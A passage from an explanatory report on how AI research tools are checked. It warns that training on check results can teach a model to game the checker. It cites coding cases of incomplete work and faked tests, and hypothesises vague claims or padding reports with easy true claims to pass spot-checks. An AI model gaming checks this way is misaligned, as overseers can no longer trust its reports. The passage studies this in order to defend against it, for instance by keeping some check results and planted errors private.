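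**A model trained on the results of checks may learn to satisfy the checker.** Site staff can also learn what monitors look at, but a developer can train a model on a huge number of check results, and training will favour any output that passes. Bodkin and colleagues list known examples from coding, including incomplete work and faked tests.

Training could produce similar behaviour in research tools. If a developer rewards a tool whenever a claim matches its cited page, training may favour vague claims that are hard to contradict. If the reward depends on a report passing a check of a few random claims, padding it with easy, true claims would help it pass, as Bańka and Chudziak's simulation implies. Neither source tested this in training.

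A developer can guard against this by keeping the results of some checks out of training and judging the model only by those. The hospital doesn't control the training, but it can keep its list of critical questions and its planted errors private. Litvak published the 100 planted errors knowing they would no longer work as a test, and pointed out that anyone could plant new ones in ten other papers.
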